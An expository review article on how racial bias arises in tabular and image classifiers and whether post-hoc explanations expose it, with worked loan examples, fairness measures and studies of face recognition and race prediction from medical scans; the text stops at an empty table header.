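# Racial bias in image and tabular classifiers, and whether post-hoc explanations reveal it

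## What it means for a classifier to be racially biased, and what an explanation is asked to show

A classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applications into approve and refuse, or chest X-rays into diseased and healthy. Banks, courts, hospitals and employers use classifiers to make or inform decisions about people. In the loosest sense, a classifier is racially biased when race affects its outputs or when its outputs are distributed unequally across racial groups, and either can happen in a model that never receives race as an input. Many classifiers are too complicated for anyone to follow, so researchers have built separate methods that explain individual decisions after the model is trained. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) observe in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that fairness and explanation developed as largely independent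 fields of research. The practical question of whether such explanations reveal a model's reliance on race belongs to both.

*Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022), a widely used textbook, describes a classifier as a function f that takes the known facts X about a case and returns a guess, Ŷ = f(X), at an unknown outcome Y. A learning algorithm builds f by searching for a function whose guesses closely match the recorded outcomes of past cases. Often f first produces a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment, which is then compared with a threshold to reach a decision. The recorded outcome may differ from the outcome of interest. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the example of a parole board that wants to know who will reoffend but has data only on reconvictions within five years.

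A tabular classifier works on rows and named columns. Each row is a person, and the columns hold things like income, postcode and number of past convictions. If race is one of the columns, an analyst can delete it, or change it in one row and leave the rest of the row alone. An image classifier receives a grid of pixels, each made up of a few numbers for brightness and colour. The same pixel can fall on a cheek in one photograph and a wall in the next, so there is no equivalent of a race column to delete or change. Any information the picture carries about race is spread over many pixels, and the person's recorded race is usually in a separate file that the model never receives.

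Race is a protected attribute, meaning that law or ethics forbids or restricts basing decisions on it. The course notes for Stanford's MSE 125, *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, list it for the United States alongside colour, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability. Race labels in a dataset record a social category, usually one that people chose for themselves from a short list. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) distinguish between the race a person selects on a form, the race others take the person to be, and physical appearance. These can differ for the same person. The United States census relied on the interviewer's judgement of race until 1960, when it began using respondents' own answers. Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, call racial categories "unstable social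 constructions".

Some well-known datasets use self-reported race. The Federal Reserve's 2003 credit data, which Barocas and colleagues analyse, cover 174,047 people with both a score and an outcome, and race comes from what those people had told the Social Security Administration. It is less clear how race was recorded in the field's most famous dataset, which comes from Broward County, Florida, and concerns COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Jeff Larson, one of the journalists who published the original analysis, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified people. Images present a further mismatch, because a vision system can use only a person's appearance, while the image's label may record the person's racial identity.

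### Three things that go by the name of racial bias

A classifier depends directly on race if its output changes when only the race input changes. The test is to change the race entry in a case, run the model again and compare the outputs. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) uses a version of this test that also repairs other entries that the change would make nonsensical, so switching male to female also changes "husband" to "wife". Hanna and colleagues report with sympathy an old objection that two people identical in everything except race are a fiction, because race shapes so much of a life. The objection is strong if the result is taken to show what would have happened to a real person of another race, but much weaker if it is taken to show only how the model responds to one of its inputs.

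Proxy dependence means that a model's output follows race because the model depends on proxies, which are inputs other than race that carry information about race. Tschantz distinguishes "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending", which describes a correlation that would exist without any model, from "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race", which describes what a particular model does. Almost any variable has some slight correlation with race, so an auditor who relied on correlation alone could call nearly every input a proxy. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) applies the same distinction to images: a set of face images may well allow a model to infer race, but a model built on those images does not necessarily do so to anyone's disadvantage. Since an image classifier has no race input, any dependence it has on race must come through proxies.

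An outcome gap is a difference between racial groups in their rates of favourable decisions or errors. Anyone with a list of decisions, races and outcomes can compute it without inspecting the model. Tschantz points out that a model may use a proxy and also produce a gap without the two being related.

An invented population of 200 loan applicants, half white and half Black, shows how far the three can diverge. Each applicant lives in the North or the South of a city and asks for a small or a large loan. For each combination, the table gives how many would repay and how many would default, and then the decision under four rules.

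| Race | Area | Loan | Would repay | Would default | Race rule | Postcode rule | Size rule | North rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | North | Small | 24 | 16 | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| White | North | Large | 16 | 24 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| White | South | Small | 6 | 4 | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| White | South | Large | 4 | 6 | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
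| Black | North | Small | 4 | 6 | Refuse | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Black | North | Large | 6 | 4 | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| Black | South | Small | 16 | 24 | Refuse | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| Black | South | Large | 24 | 16 | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |

Area is a strong proxy for race, because 80 of the 100 white applicants live in the North and 80 of the 100 Black applicants live in the South. Each group splits evenly between small and large loans, so loan size is not a proxy.

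The race rule approves small loans for white applicants and large loans for Black applicants. Changing any applicant's race flips the decision, so every decision depends directly on race. The rule ignores area and approves 50 people from each group. The postcode rule uses area in the same way instead of race, so changing an applicant's race has no effect. But among people who ask for small loans, it approves 40 of 50 white applicants and 10 of 50 Black applicants, and for large loans the figures are reversed. Decisions are therefore associated with race within each loan size, entirely through area, but the differences cancel in the total. The size rule uses only loan size and approves every small loan. Its decisions don't depend on race directly or through area, and it also approves 50 people from each group. However, among people who would have repaid, it approves 30 of 50 white applicants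 and 20 of 50 Black applicants, so its error rates differ by race.

Except by chance, a gap in approvals cannot occur without a dependence of either kind. If a rule ignores race, and its other inputs carry no information about race even in combination, then its approval rates must be the same in every group. A gap therefore means that some input carries information about race, though it may be an input, such as income, that a lender has a legitimate reason to use.

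### The fairness measures

Researchers usually report outcome gaps through a few standard measures. Write A for race, Y = 1 for a person who would repay and Ŷ = 1 for an approval. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The other two measures come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Equal opportunity looks only at people who would repay and requires that the same share of them get the loan, whatever their group. That share is the true positive rate:

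P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

Equalized odds adds the matching condition for people who would default, the false positive rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

None of these definitions mentions the form of the input, so they apply to images as well as to tables.

The size rule approves 24 + 6 = 30 of the 50 white applicants who would repay (60%) and 4 + 16 = 20 of the 50 Black applicants who would repay (40%). Among those who would default, it approves 16 + 4 = 20 of 50 white applicants (40%) and 6 + 24 = 30 of 50 Black applicants (60%). The rule approves half of each group overall, so demographic parity holds, but equal opportunity and equalized odds both fail. The other rows are calculated the same way.

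| Rule | Approval rate, white / Black | True positive rate, white / Black | False positive rate, white / Black | Measures met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race rule | 50% / 50% | 60% / 60% | 40% / 40% | All three |
| Postcode rule | 50% / 50% | 56% / 56% | 44% / 44% | All three |
| Size rule | 50% / 50% | 60% / 40% | 40% / 60% | Demographic parity |
| North rule | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% | None |

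So the rule that uses race directly passes every measure, while the only rule that uses neither race nor a proxy for it fails two. The North rule, which approves everyone in the North and nobody in the South, is closer to what people usually mean by racial bias because it combines a proxy with a large gap.

The example assumes that half of each group would repay, which allows demographic parity and equalized odds to hold together. Suppose instead that only 40% of Black applicants would repay. A classifier with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40% in both groups would then approve 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, satisfying equalized odds but violating demographic parity. Barocas and colleagues prove that when repayment rates differ between groups, no classifier whose decisions are statistically related to repayment can satisfy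 both measures. They also note that the most accurate possible predictor will then generally have unequal error rates. A gap between groups on either measure is a reason to look further, but it is weak evidence about what the model is doing.

The measures are not legal tests either, and Xiang and Raji (2019) argue that machine learning definitions often misunderstand the legal ideas behind them. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a chapter of the Barocas textbook, explains that disparate treatment in United States law is intentional discrimination. Direct dependence is the kind of bias closest to it, though a model can acquire direct dependence without anyone intending it. Disparate impact is a disproportionate effect on a protected group, intended or not, that is both unjustified and avoidable. A disparate impact claim therefore starts from an outcome gap, often one that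 proxy dependence has produced, but the gap alone is not enough for the claim to succeed.

### Why outcome figures cannot settle the matter

Hardt and colleagues show that no statistic of this type can, in general, separate the race rule from the innocent ones. In their construction, race A is +1 or −1 for two groups of equal size, and the outcome Y is +1 for repayment and −1 for default.

In one hypothetical scenario, repayment is more common in group +1, and the lender has a record of each person's past financial activity, X₂. That record centres on +1 for people who repay and on −1 for people who default, with the same random spread in both groups. The most accurate score is X₂ + A, which adjusts the person's record for race and is therefore profiling. In the other scenario, wealth X₃ differs between the groups and repayment depends on wealth alone. The most accurate score is X₃, which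 does not use race.

Within a group a, the profiling score forms two bell curves, one centred on a + 1 for people who repay and one centred on a − 1 for those who default. Hardt and colleagues give wealth in the other world the same distribution, and make the odds of repayment rise with wealth just as they rise with the profiling score. Race, outcome and score therefore have the same joint distribution in both worlds. Any test that uses only those three quantities must give the same result for a lender who profiles by race and one who looks only at wealth.

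In the profiling world, the score that satisfies equalized odds is X₂, which does not use race. In the wealth world, it is X₃ − A, which has to use race to meet that criterion.

To tell the two lenders apart, someone has to examine the model itself, or at least run it on altered inputs and see how its outputs change. An explanation might establish that the model refused a loan because of the applicant's wealth, but a person still has to decide whether that is an acceptable reason.

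### What explanations offer, and to whom

A post-hoc local explanation is an account of one decision, produced by a separate method after the classifier is trained. An attribution is a number for how much one input contributed to one output. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for computing attributions on tabular data. A saliency map shows an image's attributions as a heatmap over its pixels. A counterfactual is a changed version of a case, such as the same applicant with a higher income, used to check whether the decision changes.

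A Black applicant from the South who asks for a small loan is refused under the race rule, the postcode rule and the North rule. The user, who may be the loan officer or the applicant, sees one refusal and one explanation, and cannot tell from the refusal which rule was used. An accurate attribution would distinguish the rules: race and loan size for the race rule, area and loan size for the postcode rule, and area alone for the North rule. The last two attributions do not mention race, so the user would have to know already who lives in the South to see the connection. The user also cannot observe an outcome gap, which exists only across many decisions.

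An auditor checks the model over many cases and often has data on race and outcomes, so can compute every figure in the second table. The auditor can also pool explanations. *Explanations as Bias Detectors* (Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this by generating a local explanation for every relevant member of a group, combining them into a profile of which inputs mattered, and comparing the profiles between groups. The result depends on how the explanations are combined. Under the postcode rule, living in the South counts against Black applicants who want small loans and in favour of those who want large ones, so an average of the signed values would be near zero and area would seem not to matter. An average of the absolute values would show that it does.

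Researchers disagree about how much post-hoc explanations can show. Popoola and Sheppard hold that these methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model's reasoning is fair, because the answer depends on causal assumptions that observed data cannot supply. Papanikou and colleagues see potential in using explanations to detect bias, as long as the analyst takes care over choices such as the method of averaging. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a method that cannot certify any model as fair could still expose reliance on race often enough to be worth using.

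An explanation should show race when race drives a classifier's decisions and leave it out when race plays no part. Experiments are needed to measure how often explanations fail in each of these two ways. An explanation of the race rule that lists only loan size has missed the bias. An explanation of the size rule that includes race or area has raised a false alarm, even if that rule's errors do differ by race.

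## How race comes to drive decisions made from tables of personal data

Race can influence a tabular classifier in four ways. The developer may include race as an input. The model may rely on proxies for race. The labels, which are the recorded outcomes the model learns to reproduce, may reflect past discrimination or measure something other than what the developer wanted to know. The training data may contain too few people from one group for the model to learn what predicts their outcomes. These problems often combine, and biased labels cause the most harm when the inputs include strong proxies.

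### Race as an input, and what happens when a developer removes it

A learning algorithm gives weight to any input that helps it reproduce the labels. If a bank's loan officers used to approve Black applicants less often than white applicants with the same finances, race helps to predict their decisions, and a model that receives race as an input will depend on it directly. But if race adds nothing to what the other inputs already predict, its weight will be close to zero.

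Deleting the race column from a dataset, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness", is generally insufficient because proxies for race remain in the data, according to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025). For example, Amazon said it used no data on race to decide where to offer free delivery, but *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) notes that many of the other variables could have acted as proxies.

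A small example shows how much bias can remain after race is deleted from the table. Two groups of 1,000 people each, group 0 (a = 0) and group 1 (a = 1), apply for loans. A postcode flag z equals 1 for 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0. The groups are equally creditworthy, but past loan officers approved 70% of group 0 and only 40% of group 1, whatever the postcode. The labels therefore carry a penalty of 30 percentage points against group 1.

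A linear regression that receives both race and postcode reproduces the officers' behaviour exactly. It starts from 0.70, puts a weight of −0.30 on race and gives postcode no weight at all. Without race, the best the model can do is predict the average approval rate for each value of the flag:

- Where z = 1, 900 people come from group 1 and 100 from group 0, so the average is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 70% = 43%.
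- Where z = 0, the proportions are reversed, so the average is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 70% = 67%.

The weight on postcode is the difference, 0.43 − 0.67 = −0.24. The postcode flag is 80 percentage points more common in group 1 than in group 0, so the groups' average scores still differ by 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.192, or 19.2 points. Deleting race removes only about a third of the original penalty.

| Group | Postcode flag | People | Score with race | Score without race |
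|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | z = 0 | 900 | 70% | 67% |
| 0 | z = 1 | 100 | 70% | 43% |
| 1 | z = 0 | 100 | 40% | 67% |
| 1 | z = 1 | 900 | 40% | 43% |

The deletion also changes who is penalized. Members of group 0 who live where most of group 1 live lose 27 points, though the loan officers never penalized them. Members of group 1 who live elsewhere gain 27 points, but the 900 who live in the group's typical postcode, and who make up most of the group, gain only 3.

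If the bank then approves everyone with a score above 50%, it will approve every applicant with z = 0 and none with z = 1. It will therefore approve 90% of group 0 and 10% of group 1, a gap of 80 points, compared with 30 points in the officers' own decisions.

The general formula follows from the same steps. Let d be the penalty in the labels. The weight on the flag is

w = −d × [P(a = 1 | z = 1) − P(a = 1 | z = 0)]

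and the remaining gap in average scores is

gap = d × [P(a = 1 | z = 1) − P(a = 1 | z = 0)] × [P(z = 1 | a = 1) − P(z = 1 | a = 0)] = d × r²

where r is the correlation between race and the flag. Here r is 0.8, and 0.30 × 0.64 = 0.192. If postcode also had a real effect on the outcome, that effect would be added to w.

With several inputs, R² replaces r². R² is the share of the variation in race that a linear regression on all the inputs can explain. Weak proxies add up. An input with a correlation of 0.3 with race passes on only 9% of the penalty, but ten such inputs, uncorrelated with one another within each group, pass on about 50%. An analyst who checks the columns one at a time could clear them all and still release a model that reproduces half of the original bias. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, by Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, defines proxy use in terms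 of model components that correlate closely with the protected attribute.

### Induced discrimination

In the example, postcode influenced neither the loan officers nor the model that received race. It acquired its weight of −0.24 only when the developer deleted race. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, call this induced discrimination, which occurs when replacing one decision process with another changes the influence of an input associated with the protected attribute. They compare it to redlining, in which some banks denied loans to racial groups based on where they lived.

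Grabowicz and colleagues give the example of a discriminating clerk who sets an interest rate based on salary and race. Salary is unrelated to race, but postcode has a correlation of r with race. When race is missing from the training data, the fitted model puts a weight of r on postcode, which the clerk never considered. The researchers then simulated data in which race and two other inputs all affected the outcome, and gradually raised the correlation between race and one of those inputs. In the model trained without race, that input's influence rose with the correlation.

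The definition is useful because it supplies a benchmark. A lender may have a good reason to consider postcode, perhaps because it predicts a house's resale value. When the model also includes race, the weight on postcode estimates postcode's own contribution. Any weight that postcode gains when race is removed comes from standing in for race. This benchmark depends on Grabowicz and colleagues' assumption that no unmeasured factor affects both the inputs and the outcome. If the data lacked wealth, for instance, race and postcode would each absorb part of its effect, and the comparison would no longer cleanly separate postcode's own contribution from its use as a proxy for race.

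Removing the protected attribute from the data has varied effects in practice. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) reports results from four policy settings. Removal made models for school crowdfunding and student outcomes somewhat fairer, but disparities remained in both. It made no difference to models for housing safety. In models concerned with the mental health of jail or prison inmates, removing race made the results somewhat less fair on average.

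### Labels that record discrimination or measure the wrong thing

The loan officers' decisions are a simple case of a biased label because they record the discrimination itself, as past hiring decisions can too. Other labels record something real but only loosely related to what the developer cares about. Crime records, for example, depend partly on where the police look. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, note that even a person's number of previous offences can reflect racial bias in policing. They conclude that researchers who try to remove every biased input face a hard choice between discarding all the data and keeping biased data.

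The best-documented case of a label that measured the wrong thing comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that tools of this type assess about 200 million people in the United States each year. Unusually for a study of a commercial system, the researchers had the program's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records.

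The sample was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all in primary care at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The program scored each patient using age, sex, diagnoses, medications, costs and other data from the previous year's insurance claims, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the extra help, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

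At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at a given score. To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for enrolment from 17.7% to 46.5%.

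The cause was the label the manufacturer had trained the program to predict, a patient's medical costs in the coming year, which stood in for the patient's need for care. The same score corresponded to similar costs for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of costs understated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible reasons for the lower spending, including barriers to reaching care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

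To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models without race as an input, changing only what each one predicted. The table shows the makeup of each model's highest-risk group, the top 3% of scores.

| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
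| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group, but that group accounted for less of the total spending. This matters more to an insurer who wants to save money than to one who wants to treat illness. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost, that excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

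Doctors who saw the scores together with patients' records corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation where the hospital enrolled people at random within each band of scores.

Label bias is hard to detect with explanations because an attribution divides a prediction among the inputs and takes the label as given. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) argues that an explanation of the health-care program would probably highlight costs without exposing the unequal access to care behind them. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it follows from how attributions work. A doctor could not learn from a list of inputs, even a perfectly accurate one, that the program was predicting the wrong thing.

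### Too few cases from one group

A model trained mostly on one group learns what predicts the outcome in that group. Suppose each missed bill lowers the chance of repayment by 20 points for white applicants but only 5 points for Black applicants, and missed bills are equally common in both groups. A linear model without race must use one weight for everyone. If 95% of the training cases are white, that weight is 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 5 = 19.25 points, which is nearly right for white applicants but far too harsh on Black applicants. If the two groups are the same size, the weight is 12.5 points, which is wrong for both. More data from the smaller group helps, but a model without race or a good proxy for it still cannot fit both groups.

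If missed bills predicted default equally well in both groups, a shortage of Black applicants would do much less harm, since the model could learn the right weight from white applicants alone. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such a shortage on real data by removing some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, then testing the models on data that still included the group. In separate runs, they kept everyone but changed favourable training labels in the disadvantaged group to unfavourable ones. They also measured how well the other inputs served as proxies for race by training a second classifier to predict race from them. They scored this classifier by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

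Race is the protected attribute in three of their datasets: COMPAS, one on violent crime rates, and Folktables, which covers employment. The gaps below are differences in true positive rate, in percentage points, for logistic regression models that did not have race as an input.

| Dataset | Proxy strength | Gap, original data | Gap, group absent from training | Gap, all favourable labels changed |
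|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| Crime | 0.98 | 33 | 28 | 67 |
| Folktables | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Removing the disadvantaged group entirely barely changed the gaps. Corrupting its labels doubled the gap in the crime data, where proxies identify race almost perfectly, but had no statistically significant effect in the two datasets with weak proxies. The postcode formula predicts this pattern. When proxies are weak, the penalty spreads over everyone, and in Folktables the advantaged group's true positive rate fell too.

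Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the field has overemphasized under-representation. The evidence from these three tables supports them, but three tables are too few to rule out cases like that of the missed bills. In a census dataset where sex was the protected attribute, removing women from the training data raised the gap from 8 to 21 points. Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that when labels are even slightly biased, a group may be better off left out of the training data than included. The evidence for this is weaker. With 20% of favourable labels changed, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, but in five of those six the difference was no larger than its own standard deviation.

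### Whether a model should receive race

The missed-bills example is also an argument for including race. A model that receives race and can combine it with other inputs can give a missed bill a weight of 20 points for white applicants and 5 for Black applicants, so that it no longer underrates Black applicants who have missed one. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* makes the same case with university grades, which may predict job performance differently for people who are the first in their family to graduate. An employer's model can allow for that only if its data identify those people. The inmate mental health result shows that removing race can make matters worse in practice. Where race truly predicts an outcome, a model may still use it through proxies after it is deleted. Prince and Schwarcz, in volume 105 of the *Iowa Law Review*, expect proxy discrimination to become a more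 fundamental challenge to anti-discrimination law as AI systems improve and datasets grow.

A table seldom shows whether a difference between groups is real. If group 1 in the postcode example had truly been 30 points less likely to repay, and the labels had recorded repayment, the numbers would have been identical. A model that receives race would reproduce the difference either way. Using recorded outcomes instead of human decisions removes only some of the doubt, since medical costs are accurately recorded outcomes and still caused errors in the health-care program. Grabowicz and colleagues also raise a legal objection, which is that United States civil rights statutes bar race from influencing decisions about housing and hiring, and a model that receives race may depend on it directly.

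A compromise is to use race in training but not in the decision. Grabowicz and colleagues train a model with race, so that the other inputs keep their own weights, and then average its prediction for each person over the racial mix of the population. In the postcode example, everyone's score becomes 55%, the average of 70% and 40%, and postcode keeps its weight of zero. In their simulation of discriminatory labels, this method produced a smaller gap in favourable decisions than deleting race did. Pope and Sydnor (2011) had proposed a method with a similar aim in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, and they report that it preserves more accuracy than banning the contested inputs. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that regulators could require models that isolate the predictive power of unprotected inputs.

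A developer can apply this compromise only with data on race. It also gives up the benefit of treating missed bills differently for each group, because averaging the weights of 20 and 5 points returns everyone to 12.5 when the groups are of equal size. If discrimination has already lowered Black applicants' salaries, averaging over race leaves the effect of salary in place, so Grabowicz and colleagues recommend correcting the salary figure first. The method would also have done little for the health-care program. Its scores already predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so race would have had little weight for the averaging to remove.

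## How race comes to drive decisions made from images

A neural network trained on images learns its own features from the pixels, and some of those features may carry information about race even if nobody intended it. People can see this information in photographs of faces and skin, but networks can also detect it in X-rays and other scans, where radiologists cannot.

### Faces and skin

The best-known test of face software, *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, examined three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, that classify a face as male or female. It used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by skin type rather than race. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Raji and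 Buolamwini, retested the same companies and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped to about 17% at IBM and 1.5% at Microsoft. Amazon's product, which the first study had not covered, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women.

Later tests have mostly examined face matching, where the typical harm is a false match between two different people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms in 2019 and found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100. Many algorithms had their highest rates on African and East Asian faces, but several developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter. In 2025 the UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that British police use to search their national database. At one setting, searches produced false matches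 for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects.

All of these are outcome gaps, which can arise even when the classifier doesn't use race as a cue, for instance when the training photographs include few dark-skinned women or the camera underexposes dark skin.

Skin disease classifiers raise the same concern, but recent evidence is less clear. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) compared eight models that classify skin lesions as malignant or benign. They found no statistically significant difference in error rates or AUC between light, medium and dark skin. However, the test set had only 689 images of the darkest skin types. A difference in AUC typically had to exceed about 0.07 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate gap.

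### Reading race from scans

In 2021 Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that chest X-ray models wrongly labelled Black patients as healthy more often than white patients. This was puzzling, because the models received only the X-ray, and radiologists generally believed that an X-ray does not show a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues therefore tested whether a network could recognize race from the scan alone (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, 2022).

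Gichoya and colleagues trained standard image networks to predict patients' self-reported race, using nine datasets. The three large chest X-ray collections were MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and a private one from Emory University in Atlanta. The networks classified patients in these three as Asian, Black or white, and patients in the smaller datasets as Black or white only. They left out Hispanic patients, whom the datasets recorded inconsistently, and groups too small to analyse. The table gives the AUC for identifying Black patients, which is the chance that the network gives a higher "Black" score to a random image from a Black patient than to one from the other groups.

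| Type of image | Patients | AUC, same dataset | AUC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 208,991 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 1,326 | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 997 | 0.92 | not tested |
| Hand X-ray | 691 | 0.87–0.91 | not tested |
| Mammogram | 27,160 | 0.81 | not tested |

The CT and mammogram figures combine all of a patient's images. The mammogram result looks low now that *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* reports an AUC of 0.95 for a network trained to predict race. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues reached an AUC of only 0.66 on the chest X-rays of 1,296 patients. Gichoya and colleagues suspect this score was low because the study adjusted only the final layers of a network already trained on other hospitals' images.

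They then tested whether the networks were inferring race from ordinary differences between patients, such as body size. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, and the image networks still scored 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar body mass. Breast density scored 0.54, or 0.61 together with age, and the patients' recorded diseases scored at most 0.61. Because bone density differs somewhat between groups on average, the researchers also dimmed the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone appears, and the AUC remained around 0.95.

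Weak proxies can add up, as they do in tabular data, so the most useful of these checks combined age, sex, disease and body size. It reached only 0.65. However, the score dropped to 0.75 when a network was trained on MIMIC-CXR images balanced so that every group had the same mix of diseases. Disease could therefore have contributed more than the other checks suggest, although balancing usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may explain part of the drop.

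Other experiments degraded the images. Networks trained on low-pass filtered images, which keep broad shapes but lose fine detail, did well until the blurring was severe. Networks trained on high-pass filtered images, which keep fine detail but lose broad shapes, did well even when the team's radiologists could not tell that the picture was an X-ray. Shrinking the images had little effect down to 160 × 160 pixels, where the AUC was still above 0.95, and even at 4 × 4 pixels the networks beat chance. Adding noise to the test images lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring them lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72.

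The researchers also divided each chest X-ray into a 3 × 3 grid. An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), reports how well networks distinguished white patients from others when each square was blanked or used alone. Blanking any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. Networks trained on a single square scored 0.87 or 0.88 for the top row, about 0.81 for the middle row, 0.75 for the bottom corners and 0.60 for the bottom centre. The published paper describes most single squares as almost as good as the whole image, which is fair for the top row but overstates the results for the others. Saliency maps were no better at locating the signal.

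These experiments show that information about race is spread widely through a chest X-ray. They are weaker evidence about what a network relies on when it has the full image, because most of them trained a new network on the altered images. A network given only texture will learn to use texture, even if a network trained on full images would rely on other features.

### Where the signal comes from

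Gichoya and colleagues could not identify the cue that networks used to recognize race in X-rays. They argued that differences in how hospitals take X-rays were not the explanation, because the networks also worked on data from other hospitals. They added that patients within each of two hospitals had presumably gone through the same process whatever their race. Neither point is conclusive. Success at other hospitals rules out the quirks of one hospital, but not a practice common to many.

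The X-ray beam usually passes from back to front through patients well enough to stand. For patients in bed, staff often use a portable machine and send the beam from front to back, which changes the image's quality and the apparent position of the bones. If racial groups differ in how often they are X-rayed from each direction, this view becomes a proxy for race. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that such settings affect how networks recognize race, and that accounting for them reduced the underdiagnosis gap. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, Lotter did this by choosing a separate decision threshold for each view.

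The view does not fully explain how classifiers predict race from X-rays. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) examined computer-altered X-rays and found that a classifier gave a lower probability of Black race when the collarbones sat higher. Collarbones do sit higher in the portable view, so a panel of experts suspected that the view was the cause, but they would then have expected higher collarbones to raise the probability. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes in words how two sets of images differ, compared X-rays that a classifier had confidently labelled as white or Asian. It concludes that race prediction from medical images relies largely on non-biological cues. The method cannot establish this, because the classifier may not rely on the differences found between the two sets.

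In heart MRI, the information networks use to predict race comes mostly from outside the heart. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that networks could still predict race accurately after the researchers removed the heart from the image, but did worse on images cropped tightly around the heart. The regions that most activated the networks included fat under the skin and image artefacts, so this result does not separate the effects of anatomy from those of the scanning process.

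Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, tried to separate the effects of anatomy and contrast. Contrast, or how bright each tissue appears in a scan, depends heavily on the scanner and its settings. The team used existing networks to split each scan into an image that preserves anatomy and suppresses contrast, and a list of 512 numbers that describes contrast and suppresses anatomy. They then trained classifiers to tell Black from white participants using the original scans, the anatomy images or the contrast numbers. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the share of each group classified correctly, averaged across the two groups, so guessing scores 0.50.

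| Dataset | Original scan | Anatomy | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
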